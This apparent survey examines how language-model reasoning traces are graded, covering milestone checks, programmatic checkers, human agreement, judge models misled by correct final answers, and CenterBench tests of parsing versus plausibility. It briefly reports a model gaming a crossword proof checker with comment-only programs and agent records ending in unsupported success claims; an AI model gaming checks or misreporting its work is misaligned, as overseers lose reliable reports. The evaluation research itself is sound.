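The method detects correct work that exact match ignores. For the four lowest-scoring of eleven models, responses with wrong answers contained 46% to 59% of the milestones. Coincidence cannot explain this, because at most 17.5% matched when Gull and colleagues compared the same responses with the milestones of a different problem from the same template. Three experts per branch of engineering also read a sample of wrong answers and traced most of them to calculation errors rather than wrong principles.

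Milestones have two weaknesses as stage labels. They follow the gold solution's route, so a fully correct solution that took a shorter path received credit for only one milestone in three. They also check only numbers, so a model can state the wrong formula, calculate with the right one and pass. Gull and colleagues tested this by misstating a rule in each of 60 correct responses without changing any digit, and their program checks flagged none of them. Milestones are therefore good evidence of whether a model obtained the right intermediate results, but very weak evidence of whether it understood why they were right.

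Checking whether a trace follows the rules requires translating it into a form that a program can test. *Proving that Cryptic Crossword Clue Answers are Correct*, by Andrews and Witteveen (2024), applies this to crosswords. For example, the answer to the clue "arrived with an artist, to get optical device" is CAMERA. A language model writes out the wordplay as a small program stating that "arrived" can mean CAME, that "artist" can be abbreviated to RA, and that CAME plus RA spells CAMERA. A checker then tests each statement.

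The researchers did this for 100 clues, once with the right answer and once with a wrong answer that fitted the definition. The right answer was easier to prove in 38% to 42% of cases and the wrong one in 3% to 6%. The rest were ties, so a failed or successful proof was far from conclusive. Andrews and Witteveen also list ways in which a bad proof can pass. The language model can write a program that contains only comments, which leaves nothing to test, or it can respond to a failed statement by asserting that it is false. The checker also doesn't detect when the wordplay leaves out important words of the clue.

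*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model only to label and standardize the steps of a trace. The model labels each step with one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, verifying a result or rejecting one. It also puts the content into a standard form, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" come out the same. A fixed program then replays the operations and checks each new step against a record of what the trace has established so far. This is the second of the two standards above, which marks trace B wrong at the rule application.

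In one example, a model solving a logic puzzle assumed a case at step 66 and contradicted it at step 90. The program flagged step 90. A *process reward model*, a model trained to score individual steps, missed the contradiction and instead flagged step 112, where the first model correctly withdrew the assumption.

Experts confirmed 78% of the program's "unsupported deductions" but only 9% of those from the process reward model. That comparison may be somewhat unfair, since Li and colleagues made both methods flag the same amount of text, which could have forced the process reward model to include steps it scored as only slightly doubtful. On the harder judgment of whether a model had abandoned a line of reasoning that could still have succeeded, experts confirmed only 32% of the program's flags.

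The labels for operations were at least 89% accurate on each of the three tasks: logic puzzles, an arithmetic game and planning problems. A program can work out exactly what follows from what in all three, and in iGSM, a family of computer-generated word problems, but not in most questions that people ask a language model.

### Marking by people

Human graders can read any trace and recognize a misstated rule, but they don't always agree. Researchers usually measure agreement with *kappa*, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

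kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond chance, and it has the same form as the correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests. If the graders agree on 90% of the traces and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Agreement is high when graders compare a definite result with a definite reference. Two of the annotators for He and colleagues reached agreement of 0.89 on encoding, 0.83 on the rule, 0.80 on mapping and 0.92 on the final choice. Mapping was lowest because the same mapping can be worded in many ways. The experts who labeled responses for Gull and colleagues reached 0.966 on final answers, 0.880 on milestones and 0.781 on individual steps. Lee and colleagues used a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha,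 and report 0.885 for the type of step and 0.919 for the links between steps. However, their annotators all received traces that one person had already split into steps, so these two figures don't reflect disagreement about where steps begin and end.

People agreed far less when they had to name the kind of reasoning in a trace. In Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, two annotators read 34 traces from each of two related models, one trained to reason at length and one not. They labeled each trace as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.15 for the other.

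One of these traces was about the inference from "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle" to "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle or incinerate it at home". The model mentioned the logical rule that "P" implies "P or Q", but rejected the conclusion because burning plastic is a bad idea. One annotator labeled the trace everyday reasoning and the other labeled it mixed.

Ozeki and colleagues suspected that the annotators saw the same things in the traces but combined them differently. The annotators had also recorded whether each trace explicitly used logical language (such as "if P then Q"), appealed to ordinary interpretation (such as "normally"), or expressed uncertainty. When the researchers derived the labels from these records by a fixed rule, kappa rose to 0.48 for the reasoning model but only to 0.19 for the other. Their suspicion was therefore partly right for the reasoning model,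 but in the other model's traces the annotators disagreed even about which signals were present.

These labels describe the style of reasoning rather than its correctness, but they suggest that labeling shortcuts directly may be unreliable. Graders are more likely to agree on whether a model attached "chased" to the dog than on whether it "reasoned from the structure".

Even a modest error rate in the parse labels affects the evidence for a shortcut. Suppose the grader of the 100 invented traces marked one in ten right parses as wrong, regardless of whether the answer was right, and made no other mistakes. About 7 of the 39 "wrong" parses would actually be right, and between 5 and 6 of those 7 would have right answers, at the usual 80% rate for right parses. Removing the 7 mislabeled parses lowers P(answer right | parse wrong) from 54% to 48%, which is still above the 33% expected from random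 picking.

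## Can language models do the marking?

Marking traces by hand is slow. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test set built from recent mathematics competitions, annotators spent over 500 hours labeling the steps of 200 solutions, or about two and a half hours each. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 mark the same 200 solutions for $79, or 40 cents each. Marking programs cost even less, but they work only on traces they can translate into a checkable form. Large sets of stage labels therefore usually come from judge models.

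A judge model can often solve the problem itself, so it can mistake a bad derivation for a good one when the trace ends in the answer the judge also reached. Trace B attached "chased" to the wrong noun and still answered "chased the cat". A judge is likely to pass this kind of trace, even though it is the kind that a grader looking for shortcuts most needs to catch.

### Right answers with broken reasoning

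To measure the effect, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, took math problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning while keeping the answer. They did this in four ways:

- *Missing premises*: they deleted a fact from the question, so the solution relies on information that the question no longer gives.
- *Shuffled reasoning*: they put the steps in random order.
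- *Missing reasoning*: they removed an essential step.
- *Circular reasoning*: they had a language model write a solution that asserts the answer in impressive language without deriving it.

The researchers checked all 1,001 damaged solutions by hand. They also made two control groups of 861 solutions each, one with correct reasoning and answers and the other with both wrong. Nine reasoning models solved the original problems and graded the solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant flawless. A grade counted as correct if it was 3 for a sound solution or lower for a flawed one. In addition, 195 American adults each solved three problems and graded nine solutions.

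| Task | Accuracy of the nine models | Accuracy of people |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | at least 94.7% | 80.8% |
| Grading sound reasoning with a right answer | at least 90.5% | 83.1% |
| Grading flawed reasoning with a wrong answer | at least 97.4% | 80.3% |
| Grading flawed reasoning with a right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

OpenAI's o1, an older model, scored lowest on the last task. GPT-5 scored 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5 did best. People did only about 6 points worse at grading these solutions than at solving the problems, while o1 did 73 points worse.

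The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models. People graded only grade-school word problems, while the models' scores also cover harder competition problems, which the models graded less accurately. The best models still graded more accurately than people did.

The result also depends on what counts as a flaw. The models caught most of the circular solutions, but all of them did poorly on solutions with a missing step, and people were close to chance on those too. In one example, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip and stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution notes that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then says that he rode 25 miles between stops without showing the subtraction. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the gap and called it minor, as many teachers would. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports that its largest judge passed 95.3% of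 solutions with a deleted step, and accepts that this is defensible when the rest of the solution implies the step. Sun and colleagues had told the graders to penalize logical leaps, but their missing-step results are still weaker evidence of bad judging than their results for other flaws.

Other cases are harder to excuse. One circular solution justified its answer of 20 trucks with a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting it with the equation *t* + 2*t* = 60, which did not appear in the solution.

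### How the answer affects the verdict

The judges' traces suggest how this happens. A judge often solved the problem first, found that the answers matched, and then overlooked the flaw or invented a justification for it. Sun and colleagues sorted the traces into these patterns using another language model, which agreed with human labels only about three-quarters of the time, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

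The researchers also examined the internal activity of four open models with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from that activity. For one model, GPT-oss-20B, they trained the probe on sound solutions that the model had accepted and flawed solutions that it had rejected. On new solutions of these two kinds, the probe classified reasoning as valid or invalid with about 89% accuracy. On flawed solutions that the model had accepted, its accuracy fell below 50%.

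All of these solutions had right answers, so the fall shows the effect of a flawed solution misleading the model, not the effect of a right answer. The probe may also have learned something other than validity, such as the model's verdict. That verdict was always correct in the training examples, so a probe that predicted it would have done just as well there but failed on exactly the solutions that misled the model. However, a second probe, trained on all three groups, still did little better than chance on the misleading solutions. If the model did detect those flaws, a simple classifier could not find any sign of it.

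Sun and colleagues got stronger evidence by intervening inside the models. They took flawed solutions with right final answers that the models had accepted, added one to each answer, and recorded the models' internal activity at the altered answer. They then inserted this activity while the models judged the original solutions. Between 52% and 86% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the model. Many of these verdicts therefore relied on the final answer being right. It is less clear whether the right answer also kept the models from noticing the flaw, because a careful grader would reject a wrong answer too.

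Process reward models have the same weakness. One caught 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers. Sun and colleagues suspect that the training labels are the cause. A step's label often depends on whether a model that continues from it reaches the right answer, so a bad step can get a good label if a strong model recovers from it.

### Mistakes that nobody planted

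The effect is smaller for ordinary mistakes. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on model-written solutions to competition problems. People had already marked the errors in these solutions. Gemini detected 93.5% of the flawed solutions when the final answer was wrong and 83% when it was right.

The main study used 20,964 answers that pupils had given on a tutoring platform, each with an explanation. One question asked for (−8) − (−5). A pupil might write that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the answer is −3 because there are negatives. That answer is right, but the same reasoning gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3. Experts had found flawed reasoning behind a right answer in only 343 cases, and 71% of these came from two questions whose numbers let a common mistake produce the right answer. Question writers could remove much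 of the problem by changing the numbers.

In a test, Gemini 3 Flash caught 84% of 61 such cases and passed 94% of the sound explanations. A small model trained for the task caught 57%. Because the cases are so rare, Imran and Bulathwela estimate that even Gemini would raise about four false alarms for every case it caught. Giving Gemini more time to think slightly lowered its overall accuracy.

*ReTraceQA* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) covers commonsense questions rather than mathematics. Experts read 2,421 traces from small language models and marked the first wrong step, if any, in each, with high agreement. Depending on the dataset, 14% to 24% of all traces had a right answer but flawed reasoning. Overall, 60% of the traces had right answers, and about 30% of those contained flawed reasoning.

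Eight judge models then looked for the first error. The best, o1-mini, was given the right answers and flagged about 90% of the flawed traces, but it identified the correct step in only 68%. It tended to pick steps that came too late, perhaps because it detected the consequences of an error before the error itself. It also rejected about 18% of the sound traces. These judges are old by now, but locating the error correctly matters for stage labels, because a judge that picks too late a step could mark a wrong parse as right and the rule application as wrong.

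### Panels of judges

Wang and colleagues had several models mark each trace independently and list every defect with the step where it occurred. The models then debated the defects under a moderator that was given the discussion but not the trace. The researchers compared the results with the human labels in Hard2Verify, using *balanced F1*, which combines the share of bad steps flagged and the share of good steps passed.

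Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, scored 82.3 as a panel, while the best copy scored 69.3 alone. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7, mainly because it missed more than a third of the bad steps. The panel cost $12 for the 200 solutions, and Opus cost $79. But GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 alone, and adding four other models raised this only to 84.4. On DeltaBench, a larger test that also covers code and general reasoning, the gpt-oss panel scored 61.5 and Opus scored 58.4.

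Most of the gain came from pooling the judges' findings. Flagging every step that any judge had flagged worked about as well as debate, and beat it in two of six panels. Majority voting did much worse because the judges seldom flagged exactly the same step, so the vote discarded many real errors.

Combining judges' votes cannot catch an error that every judge misses. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a model marked records of AI agents at work, some of which ended with a claim the record didn't support. Taking three votes from the same judge barely helped, because in 32 of its 42 misses none of the three votes had flagged the record. Judges that are all swayed by a right answer may well miss the same errors too.

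Wang and colleagues also ran a panel on 1,920 solutions to AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. The solutions came from Nemotron 3 Super, which was not on the panel and got 80% of the answers right. The panel found an average of 0.99 defects in traces with right answers, of which 0.17 were fatal to the argument, and 4.86 in traces with wrong answers, of which 2.31 were fatal. It flagged at least one defect that mattered in 97% of the traces with wrong answers and 33% of those with right ones.

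Nobody checked these defects against human labels, so the 33% is not a measured rate of bad reasoning. The contrast between right and wrong answers is reassuring, but it could also arise if the judges worked out the answer themselves and searched harder for errors when the model's answer didn't match. A follow-up experiment is more informative. When Nemotron retried the problems with flagged traces, it got 71.2% right when told only which steps were faulty, and 76.2% when also told what was wrong with them and how serious it was. The descriptions evidently contained useful information, although some may have given away part of the solution.

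### What to show the judge, and which judge to use

Hiding the reference answer does little to stop a judge from being misled if the judge can solve the problem itself. The judges in the experiments with damaged solutions had no reference answer and were still misled. In ReTraceQA, showing judges the reference answer raised their average score from 55.0 to 60.8. But about 70% of the flawed traces there ended in a wrong answer, which a reference answer exposes immediately. The improvement may therefore be little evidence that showing it helps when the answer is right but the reasoning is bad.

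There is a better case for hiding other opinions from judges. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that checked whether an agent had moved a database correctly. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but one had also received a false warning. It treated the warning as expert opinion and marked the agent as failing.

A gold derivation lets the judge compare the trace with something other than its own solution. It should help most with missing steps, which a judge can otherwise find only by reconstructing the intended derivation. The judge can also be asked narrower questions, such as which noun the trace attached "chased" to, so the final answer is less likely to influence the label. Direct evidence is limited, though. Imran and Bulathwela report only that reference reasoning improved detection in preliminary tests. A judge that follows the gold derivation too closely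 will penalize valid alternatives.

Models should not mark their own traces. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to write something that met a given description and then to judge whether it did. When the description was a right answer supported by a wrong reason, agreement between the models' judgments and their instructions averaged 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05. For right answers with incomplete reasons, the average was −0.08. A mismatch could mean that the model wrote the wrong thing or misjudged what it wrote, and either would make its approval hard to interpret.

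Consistency doesn't make self-marking safe either. In a medical test, the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This is a correlation across only ten models, and within a single model, consistency did not predict which topics caused mistakes. Still, a model that misunderstands a rule when writing an answer may repeat the misunderstanding when marking it.

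Using a different model avoids that problem but not every bias. *From Calculation to Adjudication* found that judges of mathematical reasoning tend to favor answers from stronger models even when those answers are wrong.

### Correcting the reported rate

Researchers can estimate the judge's error rates and correct its counts by having experts mark a sample of the same traces. Suppose a model produces 1,000 traces with right answers, and 300 of them (30%) have a wrong parse. The judge catches 60% of the wrong parses and never flags a right one. It flags 180 traces, so the reported rate is 18%. Dividing 18% by 0.6 gives the true rate of 30%.

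Most judges also raise false alarms. Let *b* be the true share of bad traces, *d* the share of bad traces that the judge catches, and *f* the share of good traces that it wrongly flags. Then

reported rate = *bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*

which rearranges to *b* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*). If the judge also flags 10% of the 700 good traces, it reports 180 + 70 = 250 bad ones, or 25%. The correction gives (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 30%. The uncorrected 25% is closer to the truth than 18% only because false alarms have replaced some of the missed traces. If just 2% of the traces were bad, the same judge would report 11%.

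*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same correction and calculates how many expert labels it needs. In one example, the judge accepts 90% of correct responses, rejects 70% of incorrect ones, and reports a score of 30%. Narrowing the uncertainty to a range of ten percentage points then takes about 200 labels.

The expert sample has to resemble the traces in question. In the earlier table of 100 invented traces, 39 had a wrong parse, of which 21 had right answers and 18 had wrong ones. Suppose the judge catches 60% of the first group and 95% of the second, or 76% overall. Dividing the reported 18% by 0.76 gives 24%, which is too low because the judge misses more wrong parses when the answer is right. These uneven misses also weaken the evidence of a shortcut. Only 42% of the traces the judge flags have right answers, compared with 54%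 of all traces with a wrong parse, and 42% is much closer to the 33% expected from picking verbs at random.

Error rates vary by stage too. *LUCID* (2026) reports that a judge's bias depends on the type, length and position of a step. The judge was most biased against restatements near the end of a solution, marking them right 44 percentage points less often than it should have. A sample of parse labels checked by experts will therefore not correct a judge's errors in answer labels.

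The judge's error rates may also depend on which model's answers it is marking. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. For one judge, *d* − *f* was 0.18 on the first model's answers and 0.53 on the second's. Because the correction divides by *d* − *f*, applying one model's error rates to both can badly distort the comparison. In one case, the corrected comparison favored the worse model with high confidence.

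The figures in ReTraceQA show the same difficulty. Molfese and colleagues report that small models' accuracy fell by an average of 18.6 points when an answer counted only if o1-mini also judged its reasoning sound. On one dataset, o1-mini accepted 78.5% of the traces from Qwen2.5-7B. On expert-labeled traces from seven models on that dataset, it accepted 82.6% of the sound ones and 18.9% of the flawed ones. Correcting for those error rates gives (0.785 − 0.189) / (0.826 − 0.189) ≈ 94% sound traces for Qwen. But only 82.4% of Qwen's answers were right, and a sound trace cannot end in a wrong answer. The judge's error rates on Qwen's traces must have been different, and finding them would take expert labels for that model.

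## Do models parse sentences or rely on what is plausible?

Stage labels depend on a written trace and a reliable grader. Researchers can also separate parsing from plausibility using only final answers, by asking the same questions about a *matched pair* of items. The two items have the same structure, but expectation supports the right answer in one and opposes it in the other, as in the cat and waiter sentences. A model that parses both should do equally well on both, so a lower score on the implausible item suggests that expectation helped with the plausible one.

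The size of the gap is easy to misread. Suppose a model parses a share *p* of the sentences correctly in either version. When its parse fails, it gives each noun its most typical verb, which is right with probability *a* on plausible sentences and always wrong on implausible ones. Its accuracy is then

plausible: *p* + (1 − *p*)*a*

implausible: *p*

and the gap is (1 − *p*)*a*. It can grow because the model turns to association more readily when parsing fails (*a* rises), or simply because parsing fails more often (*p* falls).

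### CenterBench

Madhusudan and colleagues built a large test of this kind, CenterBench, from 360 center-embedded sentences, in which one clause sits in the middle of another. "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over" has a depth of 2 because two clauses are embedded in the main one. The verbs belong to the nouns in reverse order: the truck hit the car, the car bumped the bicycle, and the bicycle fell over. The deepest sentences have six embedded clauses, with seven nouns followed by seven verbs.

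Each of the six depths has 30 plausible and 30 implausible sentences. GPT-4 wrote the plausible ones, and the researchers corrected them by hand. A program made the implausible ones with a *circular verb swap*. Using lists of verbs that suit each noun, it gave each noun a verb that suits the next noun in the sentence, and the last noun a verb that suits the first. For example, with a doctor, a police officer and a lawyer, it could produce "The doctor that the police officer that the lawyer examined cross-examined patrolled."

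The models answered six questions about every noun, which makes 9,720 questions in all. These are examples for "The dog that the mailman startled barked":

| Difficulty | Type | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Action | What did the mailman do? | startled the dog |
| Easy | Agent | Who startled the dog? | the mailman |
| Medium | Entity count | How many distinct entities are in the sentence? | 2 |
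| Medium | Nested dependency | What did the entity that was startled do? | barked |
| Hard | Causal sequence | What series of events led to the dog's action? | the mailman startling the dog |
| Hard | Consequence | What is the consequence of the mailman's involvement? | the dog barked |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 first answered without written reasoning. Their accuracy fell from about 80% at depth 1 to between 24% and 52% at depth 6, depending on the model and version. Averaged over all questions, accuracy was about the same for the two versions at depths 1 and 2, but by depth 6 it was over 9 percentage points higher for plausible sentences.

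The gap was 27.6 points for "What did X do?" but only 1.8 for nested dependencies. This is probably because "What did the bicycle do?" contains a noun that a model can associate with a verb, while "What did the entity that was bumped do?" does not. If the implausible sentences were simply harder to read, both questions should have shown a large gap. The difference is therefore good evidence that the models used a lexical cue, although it would be weaker evidence if they did so badly on nested dependencies in both versions that there was little room for a gap.

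On consequence questions, the models instead did better on implausible sentences. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that familiar patterns mislead models when they have to follow a chain of events. But the hard questions test more than parsing. At depth 1, Claude correctly answered 99.2% of the easy questions about plausible sentences but only 44.5% of the hard ones. It had evidently parsed these sentences, so most of its errors on the hard questions must have had another source. The required wording may be one, since a model had to answer exactly "none" or "no prior events" when the sentence gave no consequence or cause.

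### Does reliance on plausibility grow with depth?

The effect is clearest on the easy questions. This table gives the plausible score minus the implausible score, in percentage points, with and without written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 is the reasoning counterpart of DeepSeek-V3.

| Depth | Claude | Claude, reasoning | Gemini | Gemini, reasoning | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
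| 1 | 3.8 | 0.8 | −1.1 | −8.3 | 4.3 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 23.4 | 0.6 | 13.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 4.5 | 27.5 | 3.7 | 19.5 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 34.0 | 4.0 | 32.9 | 16.3 | 25.8 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 32.9 | 6.4 | 30.1 | 15.8 | 27.7 | 21.9 |
| 6 | 37.9 | 2.7 | 21.9 | 10.1 | 25.5 | 20.7 |

Madhusudan and colleagues attribute the widening gap to a growing reliance on association, but the formula above supports this for only one of the three models without reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.9% on implausible sentences at depth 2 and 20.1% at depth 6, so its parsing failed far more often. But *a*, the share of failed parses where association still led to the right answer, stayed between 32% and 39%. For Gemini, *a* fell from 70% to 33%. Only Claude's rose, from 36% to 66%. The formula is crude, since it ignores lucky guesses and assumes that both versions are equally easy to parse. Still, the results are better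 evidence that parsing fails more often as depth increases than that models come to prefer plausible answers.

The study's headline figure for Claude, a median gap of 26.8 points over 36 combinations of depth and question type, is larger than most of these gaps. Claude's published scores, grouped into easy, medium and hard questions at six depths, give 18 gaps with an average of 7.7 points and a median of 2.5. The figures could agree if 26.8 is the median of absolute gaps, so that a 30-point advantage and a 30-point disadvantage both count as 30, but the paper never describes the gaps as absolute. Its appendix lists the medians beside a plot of the two sets of scores, so they may instead be the median plausible score minus the median implausible score. Either way, plausibility did not typically raise Claude's accuracy by 26.8 points.

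Madhusudan and colleagues also contrast the models with people, for whom plausibility sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Only 24 people took part, three for each of eight sentences, so each human score is based on 18 answers about a single sentence. Human accuracy on plausible sentences rose from 39% at depth 3 to 72% at depth 4, which probably reflects those two sentences more than how people read.

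### How well matched are the pairs?

The plausible and implausible sentences have the same clause structure but different words. At depth 4, the verbs in one plausible sentence are "watched scared caught saw crawled", while those in an implausible one are "handcuffed photographed bandaged delivered mail to lectured". The second string is harder to divide into separate verbs. The implausible sentences also use rarer verbs, such as "echolocated". Some of the gap may come from these differences.

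Scoring may have added to the gap between plausible and implausible sentences. The researchers checked the automatic scores for all the plausible sentences and corrected the 1.05% that were wrong, mostly for answers to "What did X do?" that were right but incomplete. They describe no such check for the implausible sentences. These questions make up a sixth of the total, so the corrections could have raised their score for plausible sentences by up to about six points.

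Plausibility is also related to word co-occurrence. A model may expect dogs to chase cats because it has learned something about dogs, or because the words often appear together. Madhusudan and colleagues reply that the two cannot be separated, because frequent co-occurrence is much of what makes a phrase plausible. The distinction matters for identifying which shortcut the model took, but it hardly matters for deciding whether the model parsed the sentence, because neither shortcut uses the grammar.

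A more tightly controlled test would swap the nouns and keep every word. "The dog that the cat chased meowed" uses the same words as the original cat sentence, but associating meowing with cats now gives the wrong answer. Such swaps are easy to construct at depth 1 but harder with seven nouns, because many rearrangements would still be plausible.

Even a perfect score on both versions would not prove that a model parses sentences, because every CenterBench sentence has the same pattern. A model could list the nouns, list the verbs, and pair them in reverse order without identifying the clauses. Only sentences with other word orders could rule out this shortcut or the simpler one of matching the first noun with the last verb.

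A different experiment does support the basic finding. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) had models answer comprehension questions while also doing a second task. When the right answer was "yes", the second task made plausibility matter more, mainly because accuracy on implausible sentences dropped. GPT-4o also often failed on passive sentences, where "was" and "by" reverse the usual order of who did what to whom. In both experiments, models relied on plausibility when parsing became harder.

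### What written reasoning changes

Written reasoning helped most where the models had been weakest. At depth 6, it raised Claude's accuracy on hard questions about implausible sentences from 15.6% to 60.8%. Claude's accuracy on easy questions about the same sentences rose from 43.0% to 91.9%. This is better evidence of improved parsing because those answers depend less on special wording. As the table shows, reasoning nearly removed Claude's gap, but DeepSeek-R1 still had a gap of about 20 points at the two greatest depths.

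Reasoning lowered some scores on medium questions. At depth 1, Claude's accuracy on implausible sentences fell from 95.0% to 82.5%, and Gemini's fell from 100% to 80%. Madhusudan and colleagues attribute the drops to overthinking. Their example is a sentence about a lawyer, a judge and a mayor that ends with the lawyer preparing "his case". When asked how many entities the sentence contains, every reasoning model shown answered four, counting the case. The appendix gives three as the right answer, but the main text gives four. Some of the supposed overthinking may therefore be a reasonable answer to an unclear question.

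The traces also contain direct signs of the shortcut. In one depth-6 sentence, the bicycle orbited the ambulance and the ambulance cycled around the train. When asked what the bicycle did, Gemini answered "cycled around". According to Madhusudan and colleagues, its trace shows that it chose this verb because the combination "makes semantic sense".

Another trace from Gemini shows why a grader should check the parse and not just the answer. The sentence's nouns are, in order, a waiter, a mailman, a teacher, a police officer and a photographer, and the question is who read rights to the mailman.

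| Verb | Correct parse | Gemini's parse |
|---|---|---|
| seated | The photographer seated the police officer | The photographer is sitting |
| photographed | The police officer photographed the teacher | The photographer photographed the police officer |
| read rights to | The teacher read rights to the mailman | The police officer read rights to the teacher |
| lectured to | The mailman lectured to the waiter | The teacher lectured to the mailman |
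| delivered mail | The waiter delivered mail | The waiter delivered mail |

Gemini gave no answer, concluding that nobody read rights to the mailman. That conclusion follows from Gemini's parse, so the error is in the parse. Madhusudan and colleagues instead describe the response as a refusal to accept an odd result.

Gemini may have chosen this parse because it has photographers taking photographs and teachers lecturing. Or it may have misread "seated" as describing the photographer, which shifted the next three verbs by one noun. These explanations are hard to tell apart because, after the circular swap, shifting the verbs by one noun gives most of the characters their usual jobs back. It would help to count how often models make the same mistake in plausible sentences, where it doesn't make the reading more plausible.

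DeepSeek-R1 answered the same question correctly after 3,498 tokens, but its trace was no better as a derivation of the answer. It concluded that the sentence did not specify who read rights to the mailman, then chose the teacher because it had to give some answer. Exact-match scoring would give it the same credit as Claude, which worked outward from the innermost clause and stated all five relations correctly in 601 tokens.

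### Newer models and other difficult sentences

The models tested on CenterBench date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones handle at least moderate embedding well. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested 31 models and several thousand people on seven kinds of difficult sentence. Four of the seven are *garden-path* sentences, which at first suggest a wrong parse that the reader later has to abandon. The models answered a comprehension question about every sentence, while each person answered a question about only one. The table shows accuracy for people and for GPT-5 at low and high reasoning effort.

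| Type | Sentence | Question and expected answer | People | GPT-5, low | GPT-5, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden path | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Did the man hunt the deer? No | 13% | 32% | 87% |
| Garden path | The complex houses married soldiers. | Are there complex houses? No | 19% | 45% | 81% |
| Garden path | The policeman saw the lights were off. | Did the policeman see the lights? No | 30% | 45% | 92% |
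| Garden path | The chef hired last month worked overtime. | Did the chef hire someone? No | 42% | 65% | 94% |
| Multiple negation | No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Can you ignore head injuries? Yes | 28% | 83% | 82% |
| Two embedded clauses | The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Who did the student like? The teacher | 32% | 98% | 98% |
| Similar nouns | The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | Did the barber climb the mountain? No | 37% | 100% | 99% |

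GPT-5 did as well on doubly embedded sentences as on reordered versions without the embedding, a clear advance over the CenterBench models. But this was a limited test of parsing. The question always concerned the innermost clause, so a model could answer it from the words "the teacher that the student liked" alone. Amouyal and colleagues also did not vary plausibility or use more than two embedded clauses.

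Older models may have been capable of more than CenterBench suggests. According to Amouyal and colleagues, Hardt (2025) found in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* that models performed almost perfectly on center-embedded sentences when the prompt included worked examples. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) warn against inferring a lack of competence from failures that may have other causes. A prompt that leaves the task unclear is one such cause.

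The head-injury sentence is the set's most direct test of whether a reader follows structure or plausibility. An injury "too trivial to be ignored" would be so trivial that nobody could ignore it. The sentence denies that any such injury exists, so it literally means that people can ignore every head injury. Most people give the sensible answer, but GPT-5 usually gives the literal one. GPT-4.1 did so 63% of the time.

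The garden-path results are harder to interpret because a model can parse a sentence correctly and still give the "wrong" answer. If a man was hunting when a deer ran into the woods, he was quite possibly hunting that deer. People answered questions about sentences of this type correctly only 19% of the time even when the sentence was reordered to remove the misleading parse, compared with 13% for the original. Most of the difficulty therefore came from the plausible inference rather than the grammar. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier comparison of people and models, in which questions that invited reasonable inferences were especially hard for both people and weaker models.

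The human scores also reflect strict conditions. People saw each sentence one word at a time, at half a second per word, and had five seconds to answer, while the models had the whole sentence at once. Comparing which sentence types were hardest for each is safer than comparing scores. In the four families of open models, the difficulty ranking of the seven types was generally closer to the human ranking for larger models. The closest match overall was o4-mini, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be identical order.

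### What models represent

A model may represent grammatical structure without using it to answer a question. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026) looked for such structure in the internal activity of 13 models. It used a *structural probe*, which transforms the activity for each word so that the distance between two words approximates the number of links between them in a grammatical diagram.

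The study compared questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" The sentence diagram puts one link between the eater and the verb in all three, so a model that encoded only the diagram should give equal distances between them. But compared with the first question, the distance was longer in the second and shorter in the third, in all 13 models and at most layers. Some theories of grammar predict this pattern because only the third question contains a complete embedded clause with its own tense.

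The differences were modest, roughly 5% to 20% of the usual distance. Chen and Chin leave open whether the models' answers rely on this information, and they cite a comparison of 32 models in which probe results did not predict performance on grammatical tests. Their study therefore makes it unlikely that models lack syntax altogether, but it does not show whether a model used syntax on a given CenterBench question.

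### When plausibility is the right guide

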